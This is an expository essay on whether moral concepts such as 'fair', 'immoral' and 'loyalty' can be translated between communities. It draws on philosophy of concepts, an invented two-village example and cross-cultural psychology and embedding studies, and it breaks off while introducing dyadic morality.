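# Translating moral concepts between communities that define them differently

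## What does it mean for two communities not to share a moral concept?

Moral concepts are the categories, such as harm, fairness and cruelty, that people use to sort actions, people and arrangements for praise or blame, and not all communities sort them the same way. A community here is a group whose members largely share a way of applying a moral word, and it need not coincide with a country or a language. Philosophers, anthropologists and psychologists have long argued over how much of one community's moral vocabulary another can adopt without loss. This is hard to settle partly because "they have a different concept" can mean several things, which an invented case helps to separate.

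Two villages each bring in sixty sacks of grain and divide them among three households, which have two, four and six members. The hill village gives every household twenty sacks and calls the division *keth*. The river village gives ten, twenty and thirty, which is five sacks per person, and calls that *ruvan*. Dictionaries translate both words as "fair", yet people in neither village would use their own word for the other village's division.

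### Word, extension, definition and role

The villages use different words, but this is the least important difference between them, because two communities can use the same word for different categories or different words for the same category.

The extension of a concept is the set of cases it applies to. Keth and ruvan differ in extension but overlap in some cases. In a year when all three households had four members, both villages would give each household twenty sacks, and each village would approve the division using its own word.

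An explicit definition, the answer speakers give when asked what a word means, can mislead. Suppose the elders of both villages answer that "each house gets what it is owed". A lexicographer who collected only definitions would record the two words as exact synonyms and would not learn about the sacks.

Finally, a concept has a normative role, which is the part it plays in a community's life. McPherson, in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, locates this role in the inferences people draw from a normative judgment when they deliberate and when they criticise one another. Lau describes it as a pattern of behaviour and sentiment in which people who judge that they ought to do something are typically moved to do it, approve of others who do it, and blame those who fail. Suppose that in both villages a household that receives a division short of keth, or of ruvan, may complain in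 public, and whoever divided the grain must then apologise and divide it again. The two words then have the same role but different extensions. The philosopher Matti Eklund, in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026), uses "conflicting alternatives" for concepts that match in normative role but ascribe different properties.

The opposite also occurs, where speakers share a word's extension but not its role. A believer in unrestrained markets who sees nothing bad in selfishness may call the same acts "selfish" as everyone else does, but without meaning it as a reproach.

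Real communities can differ much as the two villages do. In *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere*, Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello (2015) had pairs of children aged four to eleven fish for magnetic cubes, then left them alone to share twelve treats. In one condition, they rigged the tanks so that one child caught nine cubes and the other three. In Germany, the more productive child took nine treats, exactly in proportion to the catch, in 52% of pairs. Among the Haiǁom of Namibia, who live partly by foraging and value equality, that child's median share was seven. Among the Samburu of Kenya, herders whose elders hold most authority, it was 5.5, and the more productive child got the larger share no more often than chance would predict. When the experimenter assigned the cubes nine to three without any work, an even split was the most common result in all three places.

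The children divided things in strikingly different ways, but the experimenters recorded only the shares and didn't ask any Samburu child whether a word like "fair" applied to the outcome. Behaviour is evidence about the extension of a concept only if people are trying to act on that concept. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that Samburu children may have had little practice in dividing anything, because they are used to elders making such decisions. This would explain why their splits were very unequal without favouring anyone in particular.

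### Differences of fact and differences of ranking

Two villages can also share the concept and still divide grain differently. Suppose both want every household to get through the winter, but the hill villagers believe that large households still have grain from last year. They therefore give every household an equal share and expect nobody to go hungry. If they saw that those households' stores were empty, they would change the division and keep the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) describes this as a standard objection to claims of deep moral diversity, because people who agree on a general value, such as human welfare, may apply it in different circumstances or hold different beliefs about those circumstances. Religious beliefs, for instance about the soul, can also lead to such differences.

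Philosophers dispute how much moral diversity can be explained away by differing beliefs about non-moral facts. Smyth (2021) argues that such beliefs will almost always fail to explain away the kind of diversity that troubles moral realists, who hold that there are objective moral truths. Similarly, the philosopher Richard Brandt studied the Hopi people and concluded in 1954 that some basic differences between their moral attitudes and those of white Americans did not come from different factual beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) notes that Brandt's study has its critics.

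Two communities can also share a moral concept but rank it differently against other values. The hill villagers may understand need, count it in favour of a division, and still think that equality matters more at harvest. *Fair or Unfair?*, a summary by the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH) of a study of adults in Norway and Shanghai, reports that adults in both places accepted inequality between children more readily when it came from merit than when it came from luck, but that the distinction mattered more in Norway. It would be odd to conclude from this that either group lacked the idea of merit.

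An investigator can tell these possibilities apart by first giving both villages the same facts. If their verdicts then converge, the difference was factual. If they do not, the investigator can ask a hill villager what need has to do with keth. The answer "it counts, but equal shares count for more" indicates that the villages rank the same considerations differently, while "need is a good reason to give someone grain, but it has nothing to do with keth" indicates that need falls outside the hill villagers' concept.

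Real answers will often be less tidy, and sometimes the facts fit more than one description. The literature on relativism uses courage as an example. If courage means facing difficulty for the sake of some perceived good, warriors and pacifists both value it but apply the word to very different acts, so they differ in extension. If it means facing death in battle, they agree about which acts are courageous but disagree about whether to admire them, so they differ in evaluation. Donald Davidson argued more generally, from the practice of translation, that if another people seem to hold a great many false beliefs about trees, it is more likely that the translator has picked the wrong word for "tree". Whether this holds for moral words is contested, but a translator who repeatedly finds the river village "wrong about fairness" has at least a reason to reconsider which word they translated as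 "fairness".

### Thick and thin concepts

The ways a moral word can be mistranslated depend partly on how much it describes. Bernard Williams introduced the terms "thick" and "thin" for this contrast in 1985. A thin concept, such as wrong or good, evaluates and commits the speaker to little else. A thick concept, such as cruel, generous or selfish, both evaluates and describes. Not every bad act is selfish, for example, because a selfish act must involve putting oneself ahead of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that many thick concepts also depend on a particular way of life. "Chaste" is used within a certain sexual morality, and a society without that morality may have no such concept.

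R. M. Hare illustrated the difference through how listeners would react to unusual uses of a word. If someone used "selfish" as praise, listeners would still understand, but if the same person applied it to generous acts, they would suspect a mistake about the word. With "good", the pattern reverses. People can understand a speaker who calls torture good, however appalled they are, but they would be baffled by someone who used "good" to condemn helping others. It seems to follow that a translator of a thick word such as "selfish" must above all get right which cases it describes, while a translator of a thin word such as "good" must above all get the commendation or condemnation right.

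"Fair" is neither clearly thick nor clearly thin. Samuel Scheffler listed it with "just", "impartial" and "consent" as words with less descriptive content than "cruel" but more than "right", and suggested that thickness comes in degrees. So in comparing keth and ruvan, both the cases they apply to and the role they play matter, and a match in one doesn't make up for a mismatch in the other.

Thick concepts also raise a serious doubt about whether an outsider can learn a community's moral word at all. John McDowell argued that if a concept could be split into a neutral description and an attitude of approval or disapproval, an outsider could memorise the description and predict every new use of the word without understanding why insiders care. He thought no outsider could do this, and concluded that no neutral description covers the same cases as the concept.

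Ruvan looks like a counterexample only because arithmetic settles the invented case, so anyone who can count heads can predict how the word applies. If we add a household of six that burned down its own store while drunk, an outsider can no longer tell by counting heads whether thirty sacks would be ruvan. The answer depends on whether the village is concerned with hunger or with misfortune, which is a question about the point of the practice. McDowell's conclusion does not follow immediately, though, because the outsider may learn to imagine the villagers' concern without sharing it, and the cases might also have some regularity that no villager could put into words. We can test how well a given outsider predicts the use of a given word.

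### From strict definitions to degrees

On the classical theory, a concept has a strict definition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, this definition is a set of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for falling under the concept, and that determine what falls under it in every possible situation. The stock example is "bachelor", with the conditions "unmarried" and "man".

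In the villages' case, keth is a division in which every household receives the same amount, and ruvan is one in which every household receives the same amount per member. In some possible harvests one condition holds and the other does not, so these are two concepts, and "ruvan" is not a translation of "keth". They would still be two concepts if the villages disagreed about only one harvest in a thousand, because the test shows only whether the definitions are equivalent. A logician can add that one definition is narrower than another, or that two overlap, but the definitions don't measure how much.

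Satisfactory definitions are also scarce, which is a practical obstacle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives the example of knowledge, which philosophers traditionally defined as justified true belief until Edmund Gettier produced counterexamples in 1963. Dozens of papers later, they have not agreed on a replacement. There is little reason to expect harm to be easier to define. Bodily injury is the standard case, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers still argue over hurt feelings and over acts in which nobody seems to suffer, such as eating disapproved food. Rival accounts of concepts, such as prototype theory, do without strict definitions.

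The proposal under examination here is to replace the yes or no with degrees. For a fixed set of cases, one records how strongly each community's concept applies to each case, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The number might be, for example, the proportion of villagers who accept the word for that case. With invented figures, the result could look like this:

| Division of sixty sacks | Keth | Ruvan |
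|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 among three households of four | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20, 20, 20 among households of two, four and six | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 10, 20, 30 among households of two, four and six | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 18, 20, 22 among households of two, four and six | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 50, 5, 5, with the headman taking fifty | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Each column is a membership profile. The next step is to match concepts by how much their profiles overlap and to report the remainder, meaning the cases the match leaves out. Here the villages agree about the headman and about households of equal size. The remainder of ruvan consists mainly of unequal shares that follow need, which keth does not cover. A dictionary gloss of "fair" shows none of this. However, the comparison depends on the choice of cases. If the list contained only greedy headmen and equal households, the two words would look identical.

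Such lists can come from language models as well as villagers. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and many models learn from dozens of languages. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that represents a word or a text. Words that people use in similar ways have embeddings that lie close together. If "keth" and "ruvan" occurred often enough in the training text, a researcher could measure the distance between their embeddings. A short distance would show that people use the two words in similar ways, but not that the words have the same extension or role. Even opposites such as "fair" and "unfair" often lie close together, because people use them in the same conversations.

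### What a successful mapping would do

A mapping is a set of statements about how one community's concepts correspond to another's. It should meet three requirements, and the example of the villages shows why meeting only one is not enough.

A good mapping predicts how the other community will apply its word to cases that weren't used to build the mapping. This test is adapted from McDowell's challenge. The dictionary entry that equates keth with ruvan fails the test when the households at a harvest differ in size.

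A good translation also preserves a term's normative role. A hill villager who learned ruvan as "the same number of sacks per head" would predict the river village's usage fairly well, but could still say at the feast that the division was not ruvan without realising that this was an accusation. The dictionary entry, though flawed, works better here because "not fair" sounds like a complaint.

It also marks where it fails. The hill villager needs an entry for ruvan closer to this: "Treat it as keth when you complain or apologise, expect it to depend on need when households differ in size, and ask someone from the river before you apply it to a family that burned down its own store."

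## Do moral words have equivalents in other languages?

The English word "fair", the dictionary gloss for both keth and ruvan, may itself have no exact translation. In *English* (2006), a study of the cultural assumptions behind everyday English words, the linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues that no other language has an equivalent. She thinks English speakers who see fairness as a universal human concern are mistaking a local invention for human nature. Wierzbicka, whose first language is Polish, raised her daughters in Australia. They would protest by saying "to nie fair", a Polish sentence with an English word in it, because they knew of no Polish word for what they meant. Germans also borrow the word.

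### The case for "fair" as an English invention

Part of the evidence comes from the contrast between "fair" and "just". English speakers can call a medieval king just but would hardly call him fair, while they can call a schoolteacher fair but not just. They also call rules fair or unfair, and laws just or unjust. Wierzbicka's explanation is that justice comes from people who stand above others and decide what happens to them, whereas fairness holds between people who choose to do something together and accept the same rules. This would also explain why Shakespeare could write of mercy seasoning justice, while mercy seasoning fairness would make no sense.

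Wierzbicka collects uses of "fair" that do not fit a definition of fairness as equal treatment. A father can be "strict but fair" to an only child. Telling a promotion committee that a colleague is lazy can be "fair comment". A boy who finds a magazine and has it snatched away shouts that it isn't fair, although nobody was dividing anything. She thinks that in each case the speaker appeals to some rule about what people can't do to one another. Everyone involved supposedly accepts this rule, and the wronged person may protest when someone breaks it. She paraphrases this meaning in simple words that she believes every language has. The paraphrase does not specify the rules, much as the meaning of "good" does not settle which things are good.

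The history of the word supports the same reading. In eighteenth-century trial records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, people spoke of a "fair proof" and a "fair confession", which suggests that "fair" was still a broad term of approval. "Fair play" is older, but its opposite was "foul play", and the idea of rules came from the word "play". Wierzbicka suggests that "fair" later took on the idea of rules itself, so that people could apply the word to business or family life. She dates the spread of the modern sense of "unfair" to the nineteenth century. More speculatively, she suggests that the political philosopher John Locke, who derived government from the consent of free and equal people, contributed to the change.

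The nearest French word to "fair" is *juste*. When the psychologist Jean Piaget asked French-speaking children for examples of things that were not *juste*, they mentioned cheating at games and giving one person a bigger slice of cake, but also lying, stealing and breaking things. His English translator mostly wrote "fair", so English readers may believe that Piaget studied how children acquire the concept of fairness. This is Wierzbicka's most useful evidence for building a mapping, because it consists of specific cases. In English, cheating at games and giving someone a bigger slice are also "unfair", but breaking things is not.

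Wierzbicka's boldest conclusions go further than the evidence allows. She retells a story in which an Aboriginal Australian woman, Ann, asks her friend Janet, the storekeeper's wife, to open the shop on a Saturday afternoon because her daughter has been ill and she needs food. Janet refuses because everybody else has to shop in the morning, but gives Ann some of her own bread. Ann, who regards Janet as a sister, thinks she has not behaved like one. Wierzbicka concludes that Ann's culture has no concept of fairness and that Janet's has no concept of obligations based on kinship. But the two women might equally well share both ideas and rank them differently. Nobody in the story asks Ann what she thinks of the rule about opening hours, and the gift of bread suggests that Janet felt some obligation.

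### Lacking a word and lacking an idea

In January 2009 the economist Bart Wilson drew on Wierzbicka's work in an essay on the ultimatum game, an experiment in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other player rejects the proposal. The linguist Mark Liberman reported the argument that followed in Language Log's *No word for fair?*. The journalist James Surowiecki objected that English has no single word for *Schadenfreude*, yet nobody infers that Americans take no pleasure in other people's failures. He added that the game produces similar results in many countries. In a longer extract reprinted in ALTA's *Does Fairness Translate?*, he says that people almost everywhere reject offers they consider unfair, though he mentions the Machiguenga of Peru as counter-evidence and accepts that the amount people consider fair differs between cultures.

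The *Schadenfreude* example shows that people can have an idea without having a single word for it. That undermines Wierzbicka's claim that fairness can hardly guide speakers of most other languages, since her evidence that they lack the concept is largely that they lack the word. But showing that a particular community has the idea of fairness requires evidence about that community. The ultimatum game provides some, but only about dividing money, and Wierzbicka argued that "fair" covers much else. Someone might also reject a small offer out of wounded pride rather than a sense of fairness.

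Wilson replied that average offers ranged from 26% to 48% of the sum in different societies. However, experimenters had obtained averages from 28% to 44% in the United States alone by changing the set-up, so a range almost as wide can occur without a change of language. Liberman wrote on Language Log that he had so far seen no believable evidence that language affects how people play. He also found "fair play" used figuratively in poems written about a century before Wierzbicka's earliest examples. He still defended her scholarship as serious, and her comparison of "fair" with *juste* does not depend on the date.

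Readers' comments under Liberman's post help explain why the dispute is hard to settle. One Swedish reader insisted that *rättvis* means exactly "fair". Another pointed out that Swedish translators had struggled with the philosopher John Rawls's phrase "justice as fairness", because the noun *rättvisa* already means "justice", and that one of them settled for a word closer to "reasonableness". Both readers could be right. A child complaining about a slice of cake needs a word that fits the case and works as a complaint, and *rättvis* does both. Rawls needed two contrasting words, and Swedish had no natural pair. If two words can be equivalent for one purpose but not for another, then "no exact equivalent" is a weak claim. A third reader wondered whether any word has a one-to-one translation.

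The reader also recalled an anecdote about two exchange students who ask to use a dictionary in an exam. When an American teacher refuses the Japanese student, the other pupils say "That's not fair!" When a Japanese teacher refuses the American student, the other pupils say that he is *kawaisō*, or pitiable. Both groups want the same thing in the same situation, but the Americans make a demand as the teacher's equals and the Japanese pupils ask for mercy. The anecdote may not be true, but it describes a difference in the words' normative roles that nobody could detect by checking which cases they apply to.

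### A word coined to translate "morality"

Mongolians coined the term *yos surtakhuun* at the start of the Soviet era, in the early twentieth century, to translate the European notion of morality, which had reached them through Russian. *Yos* covers rules, customs and etiquette, and *surtakhuun* means roughly "things that have been taught". The term has since passed into everyday use. A moral word and the term invented to translate it are the pair one would most expect to be equivalent.

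Berniūnas (2019) tested this in *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"*. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) He asked 46 people to list as many actions as they could that are *yos surtakhuun*, and another 49 to do the same for actions that are *yos surtakhuungui*, or immoral. Most of the participants were students at the National University of Mongolia. In the first group 41% mentioned respect, and in the second 33% mentioned disrespect. No other item in either group reached 17%. The second group also named lying, being a burden to others, being uncultured, and spitting. Harm and fairness, which many Western psychologists treat as the core of morality, appeared only occasionally.

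Berniūnas compared the second group's answers with those of 60 Americans who had done the same task with the word "immoral" in an earlier study:

| Action listed as immoral | Mongolian participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 4% | 82% |
| Stealing | 12% | 78% |
| Cheating | 6% | 42% |
| Lying | 16% | 33% |
| Violence | 8% | 12% |
| Disrespect | 33% | not among the 17 most common answers |

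The Mongolian answers were somewhat closer to Chinese ones for *bu daode*, the dictionary equivalent of "immoral", which also featured spitting and littering.

Free listing, the method Berniūnas used, records what a word brings to mind, and a category can include cases that few people think to mention. Only 5% of the Americans mentioned torture, and presumably the rest do not approve of it. Similarly, the Mongolian students' lists do not show that they see little wrong with murder. Their lists were also short, at about three items each, perhaps because the task came at the end of a longer questionnaire, and Berniūnas notes that older people and herders might answer differently. The lists therefore do not show everything that *yos surtakhuun* covers. They do indicate that different examples come to mind first, even though Mongolians coined the term to stand for the Western one.

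Berniūnas also suggests that respect explains several of the other answers. Mongolians traditionally believe that places in nature belong to spirits, and may count pollution as disrespect towards nature. A Mongolian acquaintance also told him that lying is a way of disrespecting someone. If so, an American and a Mongolian could condemn the same lie for different reasons. A membership profile would show that they agree about the lie, but not why. Berniūnas accepts that humans may share an evolved sense of fairness, but advises psychologists to call it that rather than a sense of morality.

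### Comparing the company words keep

Critics can object that a study of a single word picked an unusual one. In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) instead compared 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages. They took translations from a database compiled from dictionaries and similar resources, and word embeddings from models trained on each language's Wikipedia.

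Embeddings from separately trained models are not directly comparable, because each model arranges its words in a space of its own. Thompson and colleagues therefore compared each word's neighbours. To compare "beautiful" with the French *beau*, for instance, their program went through these steps:

1. It found the 100 words closest to "beautiful" in English. The top three were "colourful", "love" and "delicate", with similarities of 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51.
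2. It translated these neighbours into French and measured how close each translation was to *beau*. For the same three words the similarities were only 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20.
3. It calculated the correlation between the English and the French similarities across all the neighbours.
4. It repeated the procedure in the other direction, starting from the neighbours of *beau*, and averaged the two correlations.

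The result is the alignment of the two words. A value near 1 means the word's closest neighbours in one language are also the closest in the other, and a value near 0 means there is no such pattern.

The French half of this example also shows a weakness of the method. The closest neighbours of *beau* are the words for "brother" and "father", probably because *beau-frère* and *beau-père* mean "brother-in-law" and "father-in-law". These compounds have little to do with French ideas of beauty. "Fair" would cause a similar problem. Of the 100 uses of the word that Liberman examined in transcribed conversations, 24 had some other sense, as in "a fair amount" or "World's Fair". An embedding that gives each word a single position mixes all these senses together.

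A value well below 1 also doesn't prove that two languages differ. When the researchers compared English with itself, using two collections of text, the average alignment was only 0.53. They also checked the measure against people's similarity ratings for 201 pairs of Dutch and English translations. The correlation was 0.33, so the measure tracks human judgment only loosely.

Numbers, words for time and close kinship terms aligned best, with values from 0.49 to 0.84. Words for common physical things aligned less well than one might expect, with values of 0.37 for "dog", 0.28 for "water" and 0.12 for "feather". Thompson and colleagues attribute the high values to tight internal structure. A few dimensions, such as gender and generation, determine the place of "grandmother" among the kinship terms, and counting determines the place of "ten" among the numbers. Moral words do not obviously form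 a system of this kind. The domain closest to them, "emotions and values", ranked 15th of 21, just below "social and political relations".

Alignment also varied with culture. The researchers measured cultural similarity by 92 non-linguistic traits, such as rules about where married couples live. The more similar two cultures were, the better their languages aligned, even after the researchers controlled for shared linguistic history and geographical distance. Culture, history and geography together accounted for 36% of the variation in alignment between pairs of languages, which is hard to explain if the differences are just noise. However, the link with culture was strongest for words about food and drink and was not statistically significant for emotion words, so the general result may not apply to moral vocabulary.

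### Do abstract words vary more?

Most moral words are abstract, so it matters whether abstract words vary more between languages than concrete ones. Thompson and colleagues found no relation between how concrete a word is and how closely its meaning aligns across languages. Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) did find a relation in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*.

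They also used Wikipedia in 35 languages, sorting words into ten groups by how concrete people rated them. Within each group, they measured the distance between every pair of words in each language and checked whether pairs that were close in one language were also close in another. The more concrete the group, the more closely the languages matched, with a correlation of 0.82 across the ten groups.

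Lewis and colleagues could check whether the pattern came from translation errors, since a machine translator may do worse with "democracy" than with "food". Their second set of texts was 38,500 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, by native speakers of 35 languages responding to a shared set of 28 questions. All the essays were in English, so the researchers could compare the same English words without translating anything. They trained a separate model on the essays from each native language, and the pattern recurred, with a correlation of 0.78. The writers had apparently carried associations from their first language into English. Essays with high marks differed less by native language than essays with low marks, but the differences did not disappear.

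The two teams probably disagree about abstract words because they measured different things. Thompson and colleagues looked at the 100 nearest neighbours of each word on a fixed list. Lewis and colleagues sampled about 10,000 words and compared all of them with one another. They found that distances within a cluster of related words, such as foods or body parts, are fairly similar across languages, but distances between clusters are much less so. A method limited to near neighbours will tend to miss the variation between clusters.

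Neither team reports much about moral words. Thompson and colleagues' vocabulary includes "good" and "true", both of which appear among the neighbours of *beau*. *Quantifying Semantic Alignment Across Languages*, an earlier version of the study by Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, gives "help", "hinder" and "power" as examples from the social and political domain. However, the researchers do not single out a moral word when they discuss individual words. They also chose meanings that are easy to translate, so if Wierzbicka is right about "fair", it is the kind of word that their list would leave out. Lewis and colleagues mention "injustice" and "democracy" to explain what they mean by "abstract", but give no separate results for either.

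These studies support a prediction about moral words more than a finding. If moral words behave like other abstract words, their associations should vary more between languages than those of "food" or "body", mostly in how they connect to other areas of life. For example, "judge", "court" and "punishment" might cluster around "justice" in most languages, but how closely that cluster is tied to family, religion or nature might vary. The Mongolian answers, in which respect may extend to the landscape, would fit this pattern, although they come from a very different kind of study.

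Even if the prediction is correct, it covers only a word's associations, not the acts the word applies to. To find out whether speakers of two languages call the same acts cruel, researchers would have to describe the same set of acts to both groups and ask which ones are cruel.

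## Are moral concepts organised around typical examples?

Most English speakers agree that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin, although they know that both are birds. In the 1970s the American psychologist Eleanor Rosch drew on judgments like this one to propose that people organise a category around a prototype, which is its most typical example or a summary of the features that typical examples have. In her account, people decide whether something belongs to the category by how closely it resembles the prototype, without consulting a definition. If moral concepts work this way, two communities could share much of a concept while having different typical cases in mind, and a researcher could try to measure how much those cases differ.

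### The evidence for prototypes

Rosch asked American students to rate how good an example of its category each item on a long list was, and their ratings largely agreed. They considered chairs and sofas excellent examples of furniture, and telephones very poor ones. These ratings also predict what people do in tasks where they aren't asked about typicality. People are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is, and when asked to name birds, they tend to name the typical ones first.

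Rosch and Carolyn Mervis offered an explanation in *Family Resemblances* (1975). They had students list the attributes of twenty items in each of six categories. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had two. Members of a category seemed to share many overlapping similarities, as members of a family do, and the typical ones had the most attributes in common with the rest.

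### Which acts count as "immoral" in Chinese and in English

Asking people to list immoral acts, as Berniūnas did in Mongolia, is like asking them to name birds. In *Immorality East and West*, Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015) asked Chinese and Western students to list immoral acts, then gave new participants a fixed set of acts to sort.

The researchers first needed a Chinese word for "immoral". Dictionaries give *bu daode*, and they checked this with 47 bilingual Chinese undergraduates in Hong Kong. Of the 16 asked for a translation, 15 wrote *bu daode* and one wrote a variant. The other 31 had to choose between *bu daode* and a word that can also mean "evil", and all chose *bu daode*.

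In the first study, 609 students in five cities completed the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…" in English or Chinese. The researchers sorted the 1,259 examples into 46 categories. Stealing was the most common in Vancouver (18%) and Melbourne (14%), and killing was among the top answers in both cities. In Shanghai, littering (8%) and spitting in the street (7%) were more common than stealing (6%), and 5% of the examples were about not giving up a seat on the bus. Students in Beijing most often mentioned failing in one's duty to parents, breaking public rules, betraying others and adultery, at 6% each. Chinese students almost never mentioned killing.

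The Hong Kong students read the same Chinese prompt as those on the mainland and answered in Chinese. But across the 46 categories, their answers correlated more strongly with those from Melbourne (0.58) and Vancouver (0.40) than with those from Beijing (0.22) and Shanghai (0.15). Buchtel and colleagues attribute this to Hong Kong's mixed heritage, especially in moral education. The Chinese word alone therefore can't explain the mainland answers. Even Beijing's and Shanghai's answers correlated at only 0.46, compared with 0.89 for Vancouver's and Melbourne's, so a mapping that treated everyone who uses *bu daode* as one community would be inaccurate.

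In the second study, 480 other students sorted 26 behaviours, taken mainly from the most common answers, into "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". The table gives the share who chose "immoral" for some of these behaviours.

| Behaviour | Canada and Australia | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a person | 81% | 75% | 42% |
| Stealing | 83% | 72% | 56% |
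| Corruption and bribery | 84% | 87% | 66% |
| Cheating on a spouse | 83% | 92% | 79% |
| Betraying a friend | 68% | 80% | 79% |
| Being disrespectful to parents | 30% | 59% | 74% |
| Littering | 20% | 35% | 67% |
| Spitting in the street | 11% | 42% | 70% |
| Talking and laughing loudly in public | 2% | 14% | 60% |

All the Beijing students who did not call killing "immoral" still called it wrong. Buchtel and colleagues suggest that these students may see killing as a matter for the law and too extreme to be about morality, since Chinese tradition has long separated law from morality. The Hong Kong students fell between the Beijing and Western students on this task. Their percentages differed from the Western ones by an average of 14 points per behaviour and from Beijing's by 15, while the Western and Beijing percentages differed by 26.

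Finally, 128 Americans and 315 mainland Chinese sorted the same behaviours and also rated how harmful and how uncivilised each one was. The share of Americans who called an act immoral correlated at 0.92 with how harmful Americans considered it. Among the Chinese participants, the share correlated at only 0.27 with how harmful they considered the act, but at 0.83 with how uncivilised they considered it.

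The two groups agreed closely about which acts were harmful, with a correlation of 0.80. The difference therefore seems to owe little to differing factual beliefs, such as the belief that spitting spreads disease and does more damage than Americans realise.

Buchtel and colleagues conclude that immorality is mainly about harm for Westerners and about incivility for the Chinese. But in their data, American and Chinese ratings of how uncivilised each act was had a correlation of only 0.14, and the American ratings largely followed how harmful the acts were. The correlation is imprecise because it covers only 26 behaviours, but it suggests that "uncivilised" doesn't translate well either. An English reader who learns that *bu daode* means "uncivilised" may still wrongly predict which acts Chinese speakers would call *bu daode*.

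### Immoral, uncultured and wrong

In *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018) asked 349 people in the United States, mainland China and Lithuania to list either immoral acts or uncultured ones. The Mandarin terms were *bu daode* for "immoral" and *bu wenming* for "uncultured". The two Mandarin lists shared 12 of their 20 most common answers, and being loud, littering and spitting were the top three on both. The American lists shared only two of their top 20, stealing and fighting. The Lithuanian lists were closer to the American pattern.

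To see whether Mandarin has a better translation of "immoral" than *bu daode*, Dranseika and colleagues tried *bu lunli*, which comes from the word Chinese academics use for "ethics", and *bu hefa*, which means "unlawful". They concluded that neither is adequate. They connect the overlap between immoral and uncultured acts with Confucian thought, in which *li*, or ritual, covers ceremony, etiquette and much that English speakers would call morals.

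Silius, Berniūnas and Dranseika (2017), in *"Bu Daode" Behavior in China and West*, had already warned against treating the English word as the standard in such comparisons. One could just as well start from *bu daode* and ask why Americans use different words for betraying a friend and shouting in public.

An English-speaking sceptic might reply that *bu daode* must then be a word for bad manners. People usually think of manners as conventions that stop being binding if everyone agrees to drop them. Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019) tested whether Chinese people see uncultured behaviour this way, without using the word *daode*. They recruited 566 people, mostly students, at a university in north-east China. Each participant read three short scenarios of a single type, such as harm, unfairness, uncultured behaviour or disrespect for family tradition. The researchers asked whether each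 act was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if people the participant respected accepted it, and whether it would be wrong in a country where everyone accepted it.

Participants held firm about uncultured behaviour and family tradition as well as about harm and unfairness. The best predictor of a firm judgment was how uncultured they considered the act, although harm and unfairness also predicted it. Participants therefore seem to condemn uncultured behaviour in a way that many Western psychologists associate only with moral wrongs. The results also rule out reading the earlier studies as showing that Chinese students care about litter but not about suffering. But 84% of the participants were women and most were about twenty, so older people or men might answer differently.

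### Loyalty in Colombia and the United States

Loyalty is a thicker concept than immorality, so one might expect it to vary less. Murray, Carmona and colleagues compared loyalty with the Spanish *lealtad* in *Loyalty from a personal point of view*, which reports seven studies with 1,984 participants in the United States and Colombia. They asked about the features of loyal people instead of examples of disloyal acts.

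First, 99 Americans and 110 Colombians listed the features they associated with loyalty. Both groups mentioned trustworthiness, faithfulness, honesty and being a good friend. 53 features appeared on both lists and 54 on only one. Other participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how central each feature was, meaning how well it indicates that someone is loyal.

The differences were mainly in these ratings. Americans gave the highest scores to "not betraying you" (6.55) and "having your back" (6.51). Colombians put faithfulness (6.49) and trustworthiness (6.41) first, followed by honesty and sincerity. They also gave high scores to respect (6.24) and to being ethical (6.19), which was not on the American list. When new participants in both countries rated one combined list, Colombians scored general moral qualities at 5.25 on average, compared with 4.20 for Americans. For features related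 to personal trust, the scores were 6.01 and 5.86, too close to count as a difference. Colombians gave somewhat higher ratings overall, but a habit of choosing high numbers would have raised their trust scores as well.

Murray and colleagues tested whether Colombians connect every virtue with being a good person. They repeated the listing and rating with honesty, and being ethical was a typical feature of honesty in both countries. The difference therefore seems to be specific to loyalty. No one in either country listed patriotism, and both groups considered it a weak sign of loyalty, although some psychologists treat it as one of the main loyalty virtues.

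One of Rosch's standard effects appeared among Americans but not Colombians. In a timed sorting task, Americans took about 1.1 seconds to recognise the most typical features as related to loyalty and about 1.6 seconds for peripheral ones. Colombians took about 1.3 seconds for both. Colombians were also much more likely than Americans to connect general virtues with loyalty, and Murray and colleagues suggest that the Colombian concept of loyalty is less sharply separated from the rest of morality. However, the Colombian participants failed to connect 43% of the loyalty features with loyalty, compared with 14% for the Americans. Careless or confused answers could produce the same pattern, so the sorting task is weaker evidence than the ratings.

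Ideas of loyalty nevertheless seem to relate to moral judgment similarly in both countries. In the last study, participants judged short descriptions of disloyal acts, such as breaking a promise to a friend or partner. Those who rated the features of loyalty as more central also judged the violations more severely, and the researchers found no difference in this relationship between the countries. The relationship was modest, and their model explained only 11% of the variation in judgments. Still, a translator can use *lealtad* for "loyalty" with some confidence that a charge of disloyalty will sound like a moral criticism, while warning readers that Colombians also expect a loyal person to be decent in general.

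### Is harm the template of all immorality?

The psychologists Schein, Goranson and Gray (2015) argue in *The uncensored truth about morality* that, despite the differences between cultures, people everywhere judge acts by comparing them with a single prototype, in which someone capable of intention harms someone capable of suffering. They call this theory dyadic morality because it involves two minds. In their view, murder is a typical wrong, much as a sparrow is a typical bird, and more doubtful wrongs are less typical, like ostriches.

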